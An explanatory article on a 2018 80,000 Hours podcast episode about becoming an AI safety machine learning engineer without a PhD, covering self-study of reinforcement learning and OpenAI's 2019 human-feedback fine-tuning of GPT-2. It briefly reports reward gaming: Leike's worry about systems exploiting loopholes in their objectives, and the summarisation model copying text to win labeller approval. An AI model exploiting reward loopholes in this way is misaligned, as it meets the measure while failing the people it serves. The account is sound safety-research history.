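# The 2018 80,000 Hours interview with Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler on becoming a machine learning engineer in AI safety

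## The episode, its guests and their reasons for leaving doctoral study

"PhD or programming?" is the 47th episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews about global problems and careers that might help solve them. It came out on 2 November 2018 and runs for about two hours. Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, both engineers working in artificial intelligence (AI) who had left a PhD before finishing it. They discussed how someone who can already program might get a job in AI safety research without a doctorate, and Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide to go with the episode.

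The central claim of Wiblin and Harris's (2018) episode summary in *PhD or programming* is that Ziegler got a job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation, whereas his PhD might have taken six years. Both guests expected that other people could do the same.

80,000 Hours had a stake in that claim. It is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good, and it grew out of a lecture that two Oxford students gave in 2011. Its name is its estimate of the length of a career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Since 2016 the organisation has ranked the risks from advanced AI as the most pressing problem it knows of, so it wanted more people in these jobs soon. Wiblin said in the episode that it would be incredible to supply OpenAI with new research engineers every six weeks.

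### What "AI safety" covered in 2018

*Machine Learning PhDs*, Richard Batty's June 2017 career review for 80,000 Hours, explains that in ordinary programming a person writes out the steps, while in machine learning the person chooses how the software learns and its behaviour comes from training. Deep learning does this with neural networks, whose structure loosely resembles the network of cells in a brain. Deep reinforcement learning, the technique Ziegler studied for his interview, trains a neural network by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical reward, such as the score in a video game.

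Most of what people want from a machine has no ready-made score, and Ziegler expected any reward a programmer wrote by hand for an interesting task to contain loopholes that a powerful system would exploit. Jan Leike, then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, had described the same worry earlier in the year when asked what could go wrong, in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He worried that someone would give a very capable system an objective that is easy to write down, and that the system would optimise hard for it and meet the specification without achieving what the person cared about.

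DeepMind and OpenAI had already collaborated on one response, learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a handwritten reward. Leike's much broader list of open problems included how a system could explore an unfamiliar environment without doing anything irreversible, and how it could pursue a goal without needless side effects. He also worried about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model makes a mistake.

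Olsson objected to calling all of this a field. She thought "AI safety" named a community of people who liked the phrase, and that their work had little in common. OpenAI's safety team ran experiments that added human feedback to deep reinforcement learning. Some staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proved theorems in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Her own group at Google Brain studied whether machine learning systems had learned the concepts their makers intended. These projects called for very different skills, so she told listeners to decide first which problem they thought would matter and then ask what it required.

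She applied the same test to Ziegler when he said that OpenAI's safety team had seemed to him to have the most promising approach, asking what it was an approach to. He answered that he expected AI systems to exceed human performance on many kinds of intellectual work, perhaps soon, and that companies and governments would have strong incentives to deploy them. He did not want the systems deployed before anyone knew how to specify what they should do. He added that even a system that only gives advice could cause a lot of damage if people followed the advice without understanding the reasons for it.

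The exchange bears directly on the question in the episode's title. If someone has decided only that they want "to work on AI safety", nobody can yet tell them whether a PhD would help.

### Two employers and two job titles

OpenAI was a young organisation whose stated mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence, roughly software as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Much of its staff worked in large engineering teams, including one that trained software to play the computer game Dota 2 and another that worked on a robotic hand. Its safety team, whose stated job was to make AI systems behave as people intend, had about six members.

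Google Brain was a research group inside Google, separate from DeepMind, though Alphabet owned both. Olsson said it did basic research on everything machine learning might be good for, such as translation, without focusing particularly on general intelligence. It had no team with "safety" in its name, and Olsson said it did not do much safety work by the narrow definition. She said it did plenty by a broader definition, which included research on adversarial examples, privacy, fairness, and ways to inspect what a network has learned. She included fairness because she thought a system that treats people unfairly is already failing to match human values.

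Both guests were research engineers, who mainly build, run and debug machine learning experiments. Research scientists mainly choose the questions and propose the methods, though they often write code too. The boundary between the two roles was loose. Ziegler guessed that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's, because the field advanced by experiment. He thought scientists also brought new ideas and a close knowledge of the literature. Olsson thought a person's title often only approximated their strengths when they joined.

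### How Ziegler and Olsson left

Ziegler studied computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent his undergraduate and master's years on formal verification, according to *Daniel Ziegler*, a staff biography from METR, an AI evaluation group he later joined. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, and Ziegler helped prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. He came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Academic research seemed the natural way to enter the field, and Stanford accepted him for a PhD in machine learning although he had almost no experience in it.

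Ziegler went on leave from his doctoral program after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do before he could produce useful research. He also had no vision of his own for what safety research should be, which he thought might matter more. He expected to find small projects that "rhymed with AI safety" but doubted that any would make a big difference.

Ziegler spent a couple of months exploring his options. He helped a little with a project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and thought about using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to forecast progress in AI. Then he decided that he liked building software and should look for an engineering job at a safety organisation. He applied to OpenAI and MIRI, and both made him an offer. He liked MIRI's attempt to formalise the idea of an agent, but preferred work he could test on existing systems. He joined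 OpenAI in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer, and had been there for about four months when Wiblin interviewed him.

Olsson's departure took longer. She had studied both computer science and brain and cognitive science at MIT, then went to New York University for a PhD in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models to study the brain. She liked the topic and the laboratory but was unhappy, and at the time she could not identify why. She would have left after two years, but the university was less generous than Stanford about leave, so she spent a third year trying to make it work. She left with a master's degree.

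Olsson expected to end up in a dull data science job. In the spring of 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom she knew slightly from MIT, and he told her that OpenAI was hiring software engineers. As a trial task, OpenAI asked her to build a programming interface for one of its tools in her afternoons and evenings. It went well, and she moved to San Francisco before she had a firm offer. Her motives were more mixed than Ziegler's. Deep learning was on the rise and offered good pay and prestige, and friends of hers were worried about where AI might lead. She noticed only after joining OpenAI how few people were thinking hard about the long term, and that drew her towards the problem. She later moved to Google Brain, where she worked on adversarial machine learning in a team led by Ian Goodfellow.

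### The case against a PhD, and the case for one

The obvious drawback of a doctorate is the time it takes. Wiblin put it at four to seven years for Ziegler. Batty gave five to six years for an American PhD and about four for a British one, on low pay, when the median machine learning engineer in industry was earning around $150,000 a year. Ziegler would have hoped to do useful safety research during those years, but he feared that he would not manage it and would spend the whole period preparing to be useful later.

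That fear came from not having a question to answer, and Olsson had the same problem. She had arrived with topics that interested her but nothing in particular she was trying to find out or bring about. She thought some people could be motivated by scientific curiosity alone, but that she couldn't. Looking back, she also blamed the solitary work and the long wait to learn whether anything had succeeded. Software engineering suited her better because people mostly do it in teams and find out quickly when something is broken.

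She compared academia to a hackerspace, a shared workshop where members use the tools for their own projects. Someone who arrives with a project, even a toy one they will throw away, can use the equipment at once, but someone who just starts plugging parts together will produce nothing. A PhD student likewise needs a project to make use of the several years of computing power and mentorship that academia offers. She therefore advised against going straight from an undergraduate degree, where teachers assign every task, to a PhD, where nobody does. She thought people should first learn how they behave without instructions, in a side project or a job that leaves some of the week open.

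Unlike a PhD, an engineering post does not require a person to come up with the research question. Ziegler had to judge which team's plan looked best, but did not have to invent one. He called this off-loading some of his opinions onto other people, and thought it worked especially well for research engineers. This seems to be the strongest part of the guests' argument, because it explains why the same person could be a poor fit at Stanford and a good fit at OpenAI a few months later.

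The contrast between six weeks and six years is weaker, because Ziegler's six weeks followed years of research at MIT and Olsson had done three years of doctoral work, so both already had research training. The two routes also lead to different jobs. A PhD is supposed to teach someone to choose research questions, which both guests said they were still learning to do. Olsson did not yet consider it one of her strengths to pick a research direction and lead it alone, and Ziegler hoped to move towards an agenda of his own. Both told Wiblin that they were learning more at work than they would have in a PhD. That is good evidence about the PhDs they started, but weaker evidence about one that begins with a clear question and the right supervisor.

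Olsson and Ziegler recommended a PhD to some people. Ziegler would have gone back if he had research questions he wanted to pursue and thought a university was the right place for them. Olsson thought a PhD was a great choice for anyone who needed long training under a mentor with very sharp research judgement, and she suggested a one-year residency at a company for those who needed less training. She said that someone who joins a department for one professor and then cannot work with that professor should leave.

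The PhD did not have to be in safety. Ziegler said it is hard to learn to do research and to work on AI safety at the same time, because safety had so few settled methods. Olsson thought that someone who took a PhD in theoretical computer science and then moved to safety would probably do well, having learned to do research in a more established field. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers whose ideas Ziegler was implementing at OpenAI, had done this. Olsson also warned against the pressure to be useful immediately, which can lead people to convince themselves that whatever they are doing is relevant to safety.

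Neither guest treated the decision to leave doctoral study as final. Olsson said that a year of building software for reinforcement learning researchers would have been a fine start to a PhD in reinforcement learning, and Ziegler felt much better equipped for a doctorate after a few months at OpenAI than he had been when he enrolled.

### What 80,000 Hours had advised before

Batty's June 2017 review was far more favourable to the doctorate. He called machine learning one of the best PhD programmes for people with a quantitative background who wanted to do good, and he recommended it as preparation for safety research. He also listed the drawbacks that Olsson later described from experience, including isolation and the difficulty of highly autonomous work. He warned that students who drop out lose most of the value of the degree, but that doesn't fit either guest well. The page now mentions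 two people who left their PhDs and quickly found good engineering jobs, a line that 80,000 Hours must have added after the episode.

According to Batty, research positions required a PhD, but a master's was enough for most other positions in industry, even at firms like Google. A research engineer on a safety team falls between those categories, and the review offered little guidance on that role.

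Leike filled part of this gap in March 2018, when he told Wiblin that employers usually required a PhD of researchers but not strictly of research engineers, who had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the research. He spent only a couple of sentences on research engineers. Most of his career advice was about the standard path, and he recommended taking the harder mathematics courses, publishing a paper before applying, and choosing a supervisor with time to spare over a famous one. He valued a PhD for the whole set of skills it teaches, which he did not think online courses could provide. He had seen people try to become independent safety researchers early on, mostly without much success.

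The November episode is about the case Leike had treated as an exception. He and the two engineers largely agreed on the facts. Like them, he knew of students whom industry laboratories had hired halfway through a PhD, and he thought that people hurried into safety work at the expense of building skills. But they were trying to fill different shortages. Leike said that DeepMind's safety team most lacked people with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience, while Ziegler's team at OpenAI had ideas that it needed people to build.

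The argument has since shifted somewhat back towards the doctorate. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave (2024) gave his impression that the field was short of research leads, people who can develop and evaluate new ideas, and that many who wanted that role were taking engineering jobs or working independently instead. He believed that those alternatives were usually much worse training for it. This casts some doubt on Ziegler's hope of growing from his engineering job into someone with his own agenda, but not on his choice of the job itself.

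## Six weeks of self-study and what they taught

In January 2018 Ziegler was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He talked to Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, about becoming a research engineer there. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning, compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team, and told him to read them and implement some. Ziegler did this full time for about six weeks with a housemate. Olsson described their routine in her 80,000 Hours guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), and Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris in the interview what went wrong.

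### What they read and built

The pair read 20 to 30 of the papers. They spent about an hour and a half reading each one alone and half an hour discussing it together, so the papers took each of them 40 to 60 hours. They spent much of the remaining time writing and debugging code in TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks.

They implemented algorithms from two families. In Q-learning, a network learns to predict how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They built the standard deep version, DQN, and some of its extensions, including prioritised replay, which trains the network more often on the past experiences it predicted worst. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so that actions that turned out well become more likely. They built three algorithms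 from this family: A2C, DDPG and PPO.

Each algorithm took them between two and ten days, and they worked on more than one at a time while experiments ran. They tested a new implementation on very easy tasks first, then on harder ones. The tasks ranged from Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, to Atari games such as Breakout, where it knocks out bricks with a bat and ball. A task that suits one algorithm can be hard for another, and even Cartpole was hard for some because the agent has to plan over many steps.

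For most of the algorithms, they stopped once the code more or less worked. With PPO, they tried to match OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reference implementations. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, they came close, though Ziegler said in the episode that they still hadn't quite matched it after a week.

Ziegler's six weeks of study probably took between 240 and about 500 hours. The lower figure assumes 40 hours a week. The higher one assumes 12 hours every day, a pace he remembered keeping in some of the weeks. Olsson's guide gives 200 hours of focused work as the minimum for this stage, for someone who already knows the basics. A person with a full-time job who could spare ten hours a week would need 20 weeks to reach that minimum, and about six months to match the lower estimate for Ziegler.

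### How PPO works

PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation, and it was about half a year old when Ziegler started. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to get more learning out of each batch of experience. Earlier policy gradient methods normally made one update per batch and then threw it away. Making several updates from the same batch often changed the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, so much that it got worse. PPO makes several updates but removes the incentive for large changes. It repeats four steps:

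1. The current policy plays for a while. In the Atari experiments, eight copies of the game ran for 128 steps each.
2. For each action, the program estimates the advantage, A, which is how much better things went than a second network had predicted.
3. The program makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. It goes over the same batch several times (three in the Atari experiments).
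4. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

Clipping comes in at the third step. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO then maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" forces r into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy took some action half the time and the action turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.6 brings r to 1.2, and beyond that point the formula gives no further credit, so training has no reason to continue. For an action that turned out badly, the credit stops when the probability has fallen to 0.4. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If a good action has become less likely by accident, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and training still pushes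 the probability back up.

None of this puts a hard limit on how far the policy can move. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to change the probabilities, but not how much they can change.

Schulman and colleagues also added an entropy bonus to discourage the policy from settling on one action before it has tried others that may be better. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when every action is equally likely. Adding a small multiple of H to the objective (0.01 in the Atari experiments) favors policies that keep trying several actions.

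### The bug that took a week

In Ziegler's version of PPO, the entropy kept collapsing as if there were no bonus. He and his housemate spent a week isolating parts of the program and checking their metrics. Eventually they turned the bonus all the way up, and it still had no effect. They traced the problem to the TensorFlow function softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits, which did not send gradients back through one of its arguments. Training uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each number in the network, and by how much.

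Ziegler named the function but did not explain how their code used it, so what follows is a reconstruction. The policy network gives each action a score, zᵢ, and the softmax operation turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ. The TensorFlow function takes the scores, called logits, and a second set of probabilities, qᵢ, called labels. It returns the cross-entropy, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ. A programmer can conveniently compute the policy's entropy by supplying its own probabilities as the labels, because q then equals p and the function returns the correct value.

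But the gradient is wrong. The function is usually used for classification, where the labels are fixed facts about the data, such as whether a picture shows a dog or a truck. According to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.nn.softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits*, gradients flow only into the logits. With the labels held constant, the gradient for each score is softmax(z)ᵢ − qᵢ. Here q and softmax(z) both equal p, so the gradient is exactly zero, and a larger bonus doesn't change that.

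The correct gradient of the entropy is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H). For a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325, and the gradients are about −0.198 for the first score and +0.198 for the second. A working bonus would therefore lower the score of the more likely action and raise the other, while the faulty one changed neither.

If the reconstruction is right, it also explains why the bug was so hard to find. Anyone who printed the entropy would have seen an accurate number going down, just as they would if the bonus were too small. Setting the bonus absurdly high was a good test because it distinguishes a weak bonus from one that has no effect. TensorFlow's developers replaced the function while the pair were still working on their code. The new version, *softmax cross entropy with logits v2*, sends gradients into both arguments, which supplies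 the missing term.

Olsson found the story very familiar. She said a programmer can step through ordinary software until something goes wrong, but when a number in a machine learning program comes out too big, there may be no single line that caused it. She relied on very simple sanity checks, such as whether a network can memorise its training data. If it can't, there is little point in adjusting anything subtler.

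### Details missing from the papers

Fixing bugs did not close the gap with Baselines. When the pair compared the two programs, they noticed that Baselines prepared the Atari images differently before passing them to the network. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that these details mattered more than the bugs the pair had fixed.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a line-by-line study of the Baselines code, explains what the image processing is for. The program converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which saves a lot of computation. Some Atari games draw certain objects only on even frames and others only on odd ones, so the program takes the brighter value of each pixel across two successive frames to keep objects from vanishing.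 It then stacks the last four processed images so that the network can work out which way things are moving, such as the ball in Breakout, whose direction can't be seen in a single image.

Later research supports Ziegler's general point. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked at nine features of the Baselines code that the PPO paper barely mentions or omits. These include rescaling the rewards, choosing the network's starting weights in a particular way and gradually reducing the size of the updates. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with and without such features, using both PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy. Each average reward below is based on at least 80 agents.

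| Simulated robot | PPO without the details | PPO with the details | TRPO without the details | TRPO with the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,735 | 3,292 | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| Hopper | 2,142 | 2,513 | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| Humanoid | 674 | 806 | 586 | 1,030 |

The details raised PPO's reward by 17% to 20%. Switching between PPO and TRPO generally made less difference, and TRPO with the details did best of all on the humanoid robot. Even the clipping mattered less than it had seemed. Schulman and colleagues had found that PPO scored −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with it, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0, although a single task made the score negative. Engstrom and colleagues removed the clipping but carefully tuned the other details, and this version beat the bare PPO algorithm on all three robots.

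This is only an indirect test of what Ziegler noticed, because the robots do not learn from images and the experiment left out frame stacking and the rest of the Atari processing. The ICLR Blog Track post is closer to his case, since nine of its 37 details are specific to Atari and include everything he mentioned. But its purpose was to reproduce Baselines faithfully, so it did not remove the details one at a time to measure their effects. It does report informally that the first update changed the policy enormously when pixel values were not divided by 255 to scale them from 0 to 1. Ziegler's claim is plausible, but neither study measured whether image processing matters more than typical bugs.

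Baselines was also a less consistent standard for comparison than it looked. The Breakout score for OpenAI's own PPO code was 274.8 in the 2017 paper and 114.26 in a later benchmark, and the final version of the code scored about 409 when the post's researchers ran it. A learner who fell short of one of these scores might have matched another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, a paper from the same period, explains that published scores are also hard to interpret because both the test environments and the methods involve chance.

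The problem persisted when researchers moved from games to language. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Liu and Von Werra went through the code for OpenAI's 2019 work on training language models with human feedback and again found important details that people often overlook.

### How much theory they needed

Olsson had learned to distrust papers for the same reason. She had more success reading open-source implementations line by line and making sure she understood every choice, such as why the programmer had normalised a quantity in a certain way. She added anything she couldn't explain to her list of things to learn. Ziegler agreed that reproducing a paper is very hard without existing code to look at, and he had consulted Baselines often.

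At work, Ziegler needed only basic probability (including expected values, variance and unbiased estimators), a good understanding of linear algebra, and enough multivariable calculus to take gradients. He did not need to know all the ways to decompose a matrix or how to do complicated surface integrals. Olsson thought that understanding a few ideas well mattered more than being able to do many calculations. TensorFlow will calculate a gradient, she said, but someone who does not know what a gradient is won't think of inspecting one. With the entropy bug, for example, the calculus takes a couple of lines, and the hard part was suspecting that the gradient was missing.

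Olsson also told people to replace "learn X" with "learn to do X". People can tell whether their DQN plays Atari, but not when they have finished learning reinforcement learning. The choice of task depends on the job. She had never implemented PPO because none of her projects had required it. Ziegler thought he could have learned most of the same things by reproducing papers from a quite different area, such as image generation. He valued the practice in turning the mathematics in a paper into a working program.

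Her one reservation about starting with papers was that they give a beginner no sequence of small steps and no way to tell whether the work is on track. She suggested that people who got stuck take a practical online course first.

Achiam was already working to fill this gap with *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, which OpenAI released soon after the interview. It combined his reading list with an introduction to the theory, some exercises, an essay on becoming a researcher and short, readable implementations of six algorithms, including PPO and DDPG. *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels* followed the essay's advice in choosing DQN as a next project. *challenges of spinning up* (2023) describes nearly finishing implementations of all six algorithms, but finding the literature overwhelming and the reading list somewhat out of date. Spinning Up makes Ziegler's method easier to copy, though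 perhaps also less like the original. The ICLR Blog Track comparison lists only simulated-robot scores for Spinning Up's PPO code, not Atari scores, so someone who used only the package might never have run into the image-processing problems that taught Ziegler so much.

### Whether reproducing a paper shows aptitude

Ziegler suggested that anyone unsure about this kind of work should spend a couple of days trying to reproduce a machine learning paper. They would soon notice if they found the work unbearable. He had seen smart people and good software engineers do trials on OpenAI's safety team and decide that machine learning was too much of a pain. One of them went to work at MIRI instead.

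Wiblin then read a stricter version from Paul Christiano, who had proposed testing whether potential research engineers could properly implement a model from a paper within a set number of hours. Olsson doubted that this would be quick. She remembered an OpenAI engineer who spent a month debugging a clean implementation of one algorithm, and she did not think a weekend here and there would give a good signal. Ziegler was also reluctant to name a number of hours, because the time needed depends heavily on the paper, the standard of performance and how much existing code the person looks at.

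Ziegler's phrase "a couple of days" could be misleading, because he and his housemate kept different hours and between them coded or debugged for about 16 hours a day. At that rate, they typically needed two days to get the basics of a paper working, and more than a week when they tried to match published performance. Two such days come to 32 hours, or four ordinary working days for one person. A week comes to 112 hours, or nearly three working weeks, which is not far from Olsson's month.

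*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) gives a fuller account of how long a reproduction can take. Matthew Rahtz chose the paper in which OpenAI and DeepMind had trained agents on human feedback, the line of research Ziegler was about to join. He planned to spend three months on it as a side project but took about eight, and he paid around $850 for computing. Getting the code to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first implementation. One problem with the normalisation of rewards and pixels held him up for a couple of months, and he found it almost by accident. Near the end, he reran a configuration that had worked before, and it succeeded only one time in three.

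Rahtz would have failed a test with a strict time limit, and so would Ziegler during the week of the entropy bug. The result depends partly on which bug a person happens to hit. Ziegler's test of a couple of days seems a reasonable way to find out whether someone can stand the work, which is mostly how he meant it. It is a poor measure of ability, especially for someone working alone without a reference implementation, and Olsson was right to warn people against reading much into a slow start.

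Rahtz also felt that the exercise had improved his engineering a lot, but he noticed little change in his research ability, which he had hoped to develop. He now thought the harder part of research was coming up with ideas that were both interesting and feasible, and that he might have learned more about this by reading influential papers and writing critiques of them. The exercise suited Ziegler well because he wanted a job implementing other people's ideas, and candidates for research engineer at OpenAI had to write TensorFlow code and talk about machine learning in their interview.

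Preparing so directly for the job left gaps in Ziegler's knowledge. After the six weeks, he could discuss the main ideas in reinforcement learning and implement and debug the algorithms, but he told Wiblin and Harris that his knowledge was still "pretty shaky". In the job interviews, he had "skated by on" many basics of machine learning that he didn't understand well. Looking back, he wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and the mathematics.

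## What engineers contributed to safety research

At OpenAI, Ziegler did much of the implementation for two research scientists, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who had designed methods for training AI systems with human help. He told Wiblin and Harris that this got the safety team working prototypes sooner and gave Christiano and Irving more time to think about how the methods should work.

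His estimate that about 75% of the work scientists and engineers do is the same gives a rough idea of how much time an engineer can save a scientist. If a scientist spends three-quarters of the week building models, running experiments and fixing bugs, a quarter is left for reading and new ideas. An engineer who takes on a third of the shared work doubles that time. This probably overstates the gain, because scientists often get their next idea from running an experiment, and explaining an idea to an engineer takes time.

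Wiblin asked Ziegler what would have happened if OpenAI had not hired him. Ziegler thought the team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least the next half year. The team was hiring good people as fast as it could find them, so the second engineer, who arrived about four months after Ziegler, and the third, who was due within days of the interview, would probably have come anyway and would not have filled his place. Ziegler expected people to become easier to replace as the team grew and attracted more applicants. His estimate is plausible, but he was a new employee guessing about his own job.

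### Four kinds of skill

Olsson divided the work into four kinds of skill:

- **Ordinary software engineering:** building environments for reinforcement learning, a system through which people submit feedback, or a dashboard where researchers can see their experiments.
- **Machine learning implementation:** turning an idea for an algorithm into TensorFlow code, or working out why the code doesn't produce the expected results.
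- **Research direction:** choosing which problems and approaches to try next.
- **Theory:** proving, for example, a limit on how well a system can learn under certain assumptions about its data.

The mix of engineering and theory depends on the project. Making reinforcement learning agents run faster on more machines probably takes no theory, while proving an impossibility theorem about adversarial examples takes a lot. Ziegler's team had just opened a post for a software engineer with no machine learning experience, whose tasks might include building a website to collect training data from people. Olsson said many teams also needed technically competent managers.

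At OpenAI, Olsson worked on Universe, an attempt to turn almost any computer game into a training environment. It failed to catch on with researchers. Olsson thought this was partly because the games ran only in real time, when progress depended on running them faster, and partly because nobody could be sure what reward signal an agent was getting. She then worked on the evaluation system for the Dota 2 project, which did well. An agent that trains by playing against itself always ties, so the team couldn't tell from its results whether it was improving. They therefore made earlier and later versions play each other and tracked how often each won.

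By contrast, Olsson's group of eight to ten people at Google Brain was short of mentors. Research on adversarial examples had an agreed set of questions and tools, so an engineer who knew TensorFlow and could follow the papers could start on new attacks and defences at once. But the group's experienced members were already spending as much time training others as they wanted to, and another engineer would have added to their load, at least at first.

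Olsson also thought the research on adversarial examples would have to change, because nobody was likely to attack a real system by slightly altering every pixel of an image. She said her own technical output had not yet had much impact, although it was teaching her what she needed. So the episode's evidence that an engineer could be immediately valuable comes mainly from Ziegler's team.

### From backflips to language

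Before Ziegler arrived, the safety team had tested learning from human feedback on simple tasks. In one experiment, the researchers wanted a simulated robot, little more than a hopping leg, to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. A person watched two attempts side by side and chose the better one. A model learned from these choices to predict how much reward a movement deserved, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn the predicted reward. This method took a few hundred comparisons and worked much better than using a formula.

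Ziegler acknowledged that nobody needs a robot leg to do backflips, and the team wanted to apply the method to language. Christiano's more ambitious proposal, amplification, depended on it. Amplification is meant for questions whose answers are too hard for a person to check, such as how good a transit system design is. In principle, someone gets ten minutes to think about the question and can hand parts of it, such as the system's cost and economic benefit, to other people. They also get ten minutes each and can hand on smaller questions. A machine learning system would learn to imitate these people and eventually to predict their final answer directly. Ziegler said this was out of reach in 2018, but he wanted to start early on getting language models to learn from people.

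About four people were working on the language project, compared with the one or two usual for the team's projects. They published their results in September 2019, with Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon as joint first authors and Christiano and Irving among the six other authors.

### How the 2019 experiment worked

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time, that had 774 million adjustable numbers. It could continue a piece of text, but nobody had trained it on what people wanted from the continuation. They added that training in three steps:

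1. GPT-2 reads some text, x, and writes four possible responses. A paid labeller picks the best one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response, y, a score, r(x, y), that predicts the labellers' choices.
3. PPO, one of the algorithms Ziegler had practised on, trains GPT-2 to write responses with high scores. The team used the implementation from OpenAI Baselines.

In the second step, the predicted probability that a labeller picks response b is

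e^r(x, y_b) / [e^r(x, y₀) + e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂) + e^r(x, y₃)]

For instance, if the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first response has a 61% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The third step does not use the score alone. It maximises

R = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes the response, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes it, and β is a small number. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from its original way of writing. Suppose the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1, the value for news summaries, the summary loses 0.3 points. The scores of the original model's responses have a standard deviation of 1, so this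 is a noticeable but affordable cost.

Without the penalty, the model finds text that scores highly but that nobody would write. One such sample began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The penalty also acts as an entropy bonus, the part of PPO that had failed in Ziegler's code.

### What the labellers rewarded

The method worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made little difference.

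Training the model to summarize took 60,000 human comparisons, and the results were stranger. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same work. They show the percentage of summary sentences that did not appear in the source and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate.

| Version of GPT-2 | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
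|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on existing summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 | 8 |
| Trained on human feedback | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 | 26 |
| Trained on both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 | 11 |

The model trained on feedback alone was accurate because it mostly copied from the source text. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. They liked those of a simple program that copied the first three sentences slightly more. The researchers, however, thought the human-written summaries were better.

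The instructions had told labellers to penalise false statements, but not copying. A labeller can check a copied sentence quickly, so Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many were using copying as a shortcut for accuracy. Ziegler had expected handwritten rewards to contain loopholes, and the reward his team learned from people turned out to have one too. The judgements were also hard to make consistently. Two researchers chose the same best response out of four only about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller agreed about 40% of the time.

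Some of the team's problems were in engineering. For the summaries, labellers judged new output while the model was still training, so the team had to collect labels, retrain the reward model and train GPT-2 in one connected system. A bug in any part broke the whole run, and the team often discovered bad labelling only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in large batches in future so that they could check and debug each part separately.

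While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text labellers liked least. Reversing the total reward would normally produce gibberish, because the total includes a penalty for departing from natural language, and reversing that penalty rewards the model for doing so. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals presumably cancelled out. The model therefore kept writing fluent English as it was trained towards the lowest ratings. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training was over. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt the production line.

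The incident supports the episode's case for engineers better than anything the guests said. The research idea was sound, but an error in the code made the output as bad as possible.

### Whether the research made AI safer

This experiment led fairly directly to commercial chat models. Ziegler co-wrote two sequels at OpenAI, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), both listed in the computer science bibliography dblp. OpenAI then hired about 40 contractors and used their examples and preferences to train GPT-3, a much larger language model, to follow written instructions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained with the same general method.

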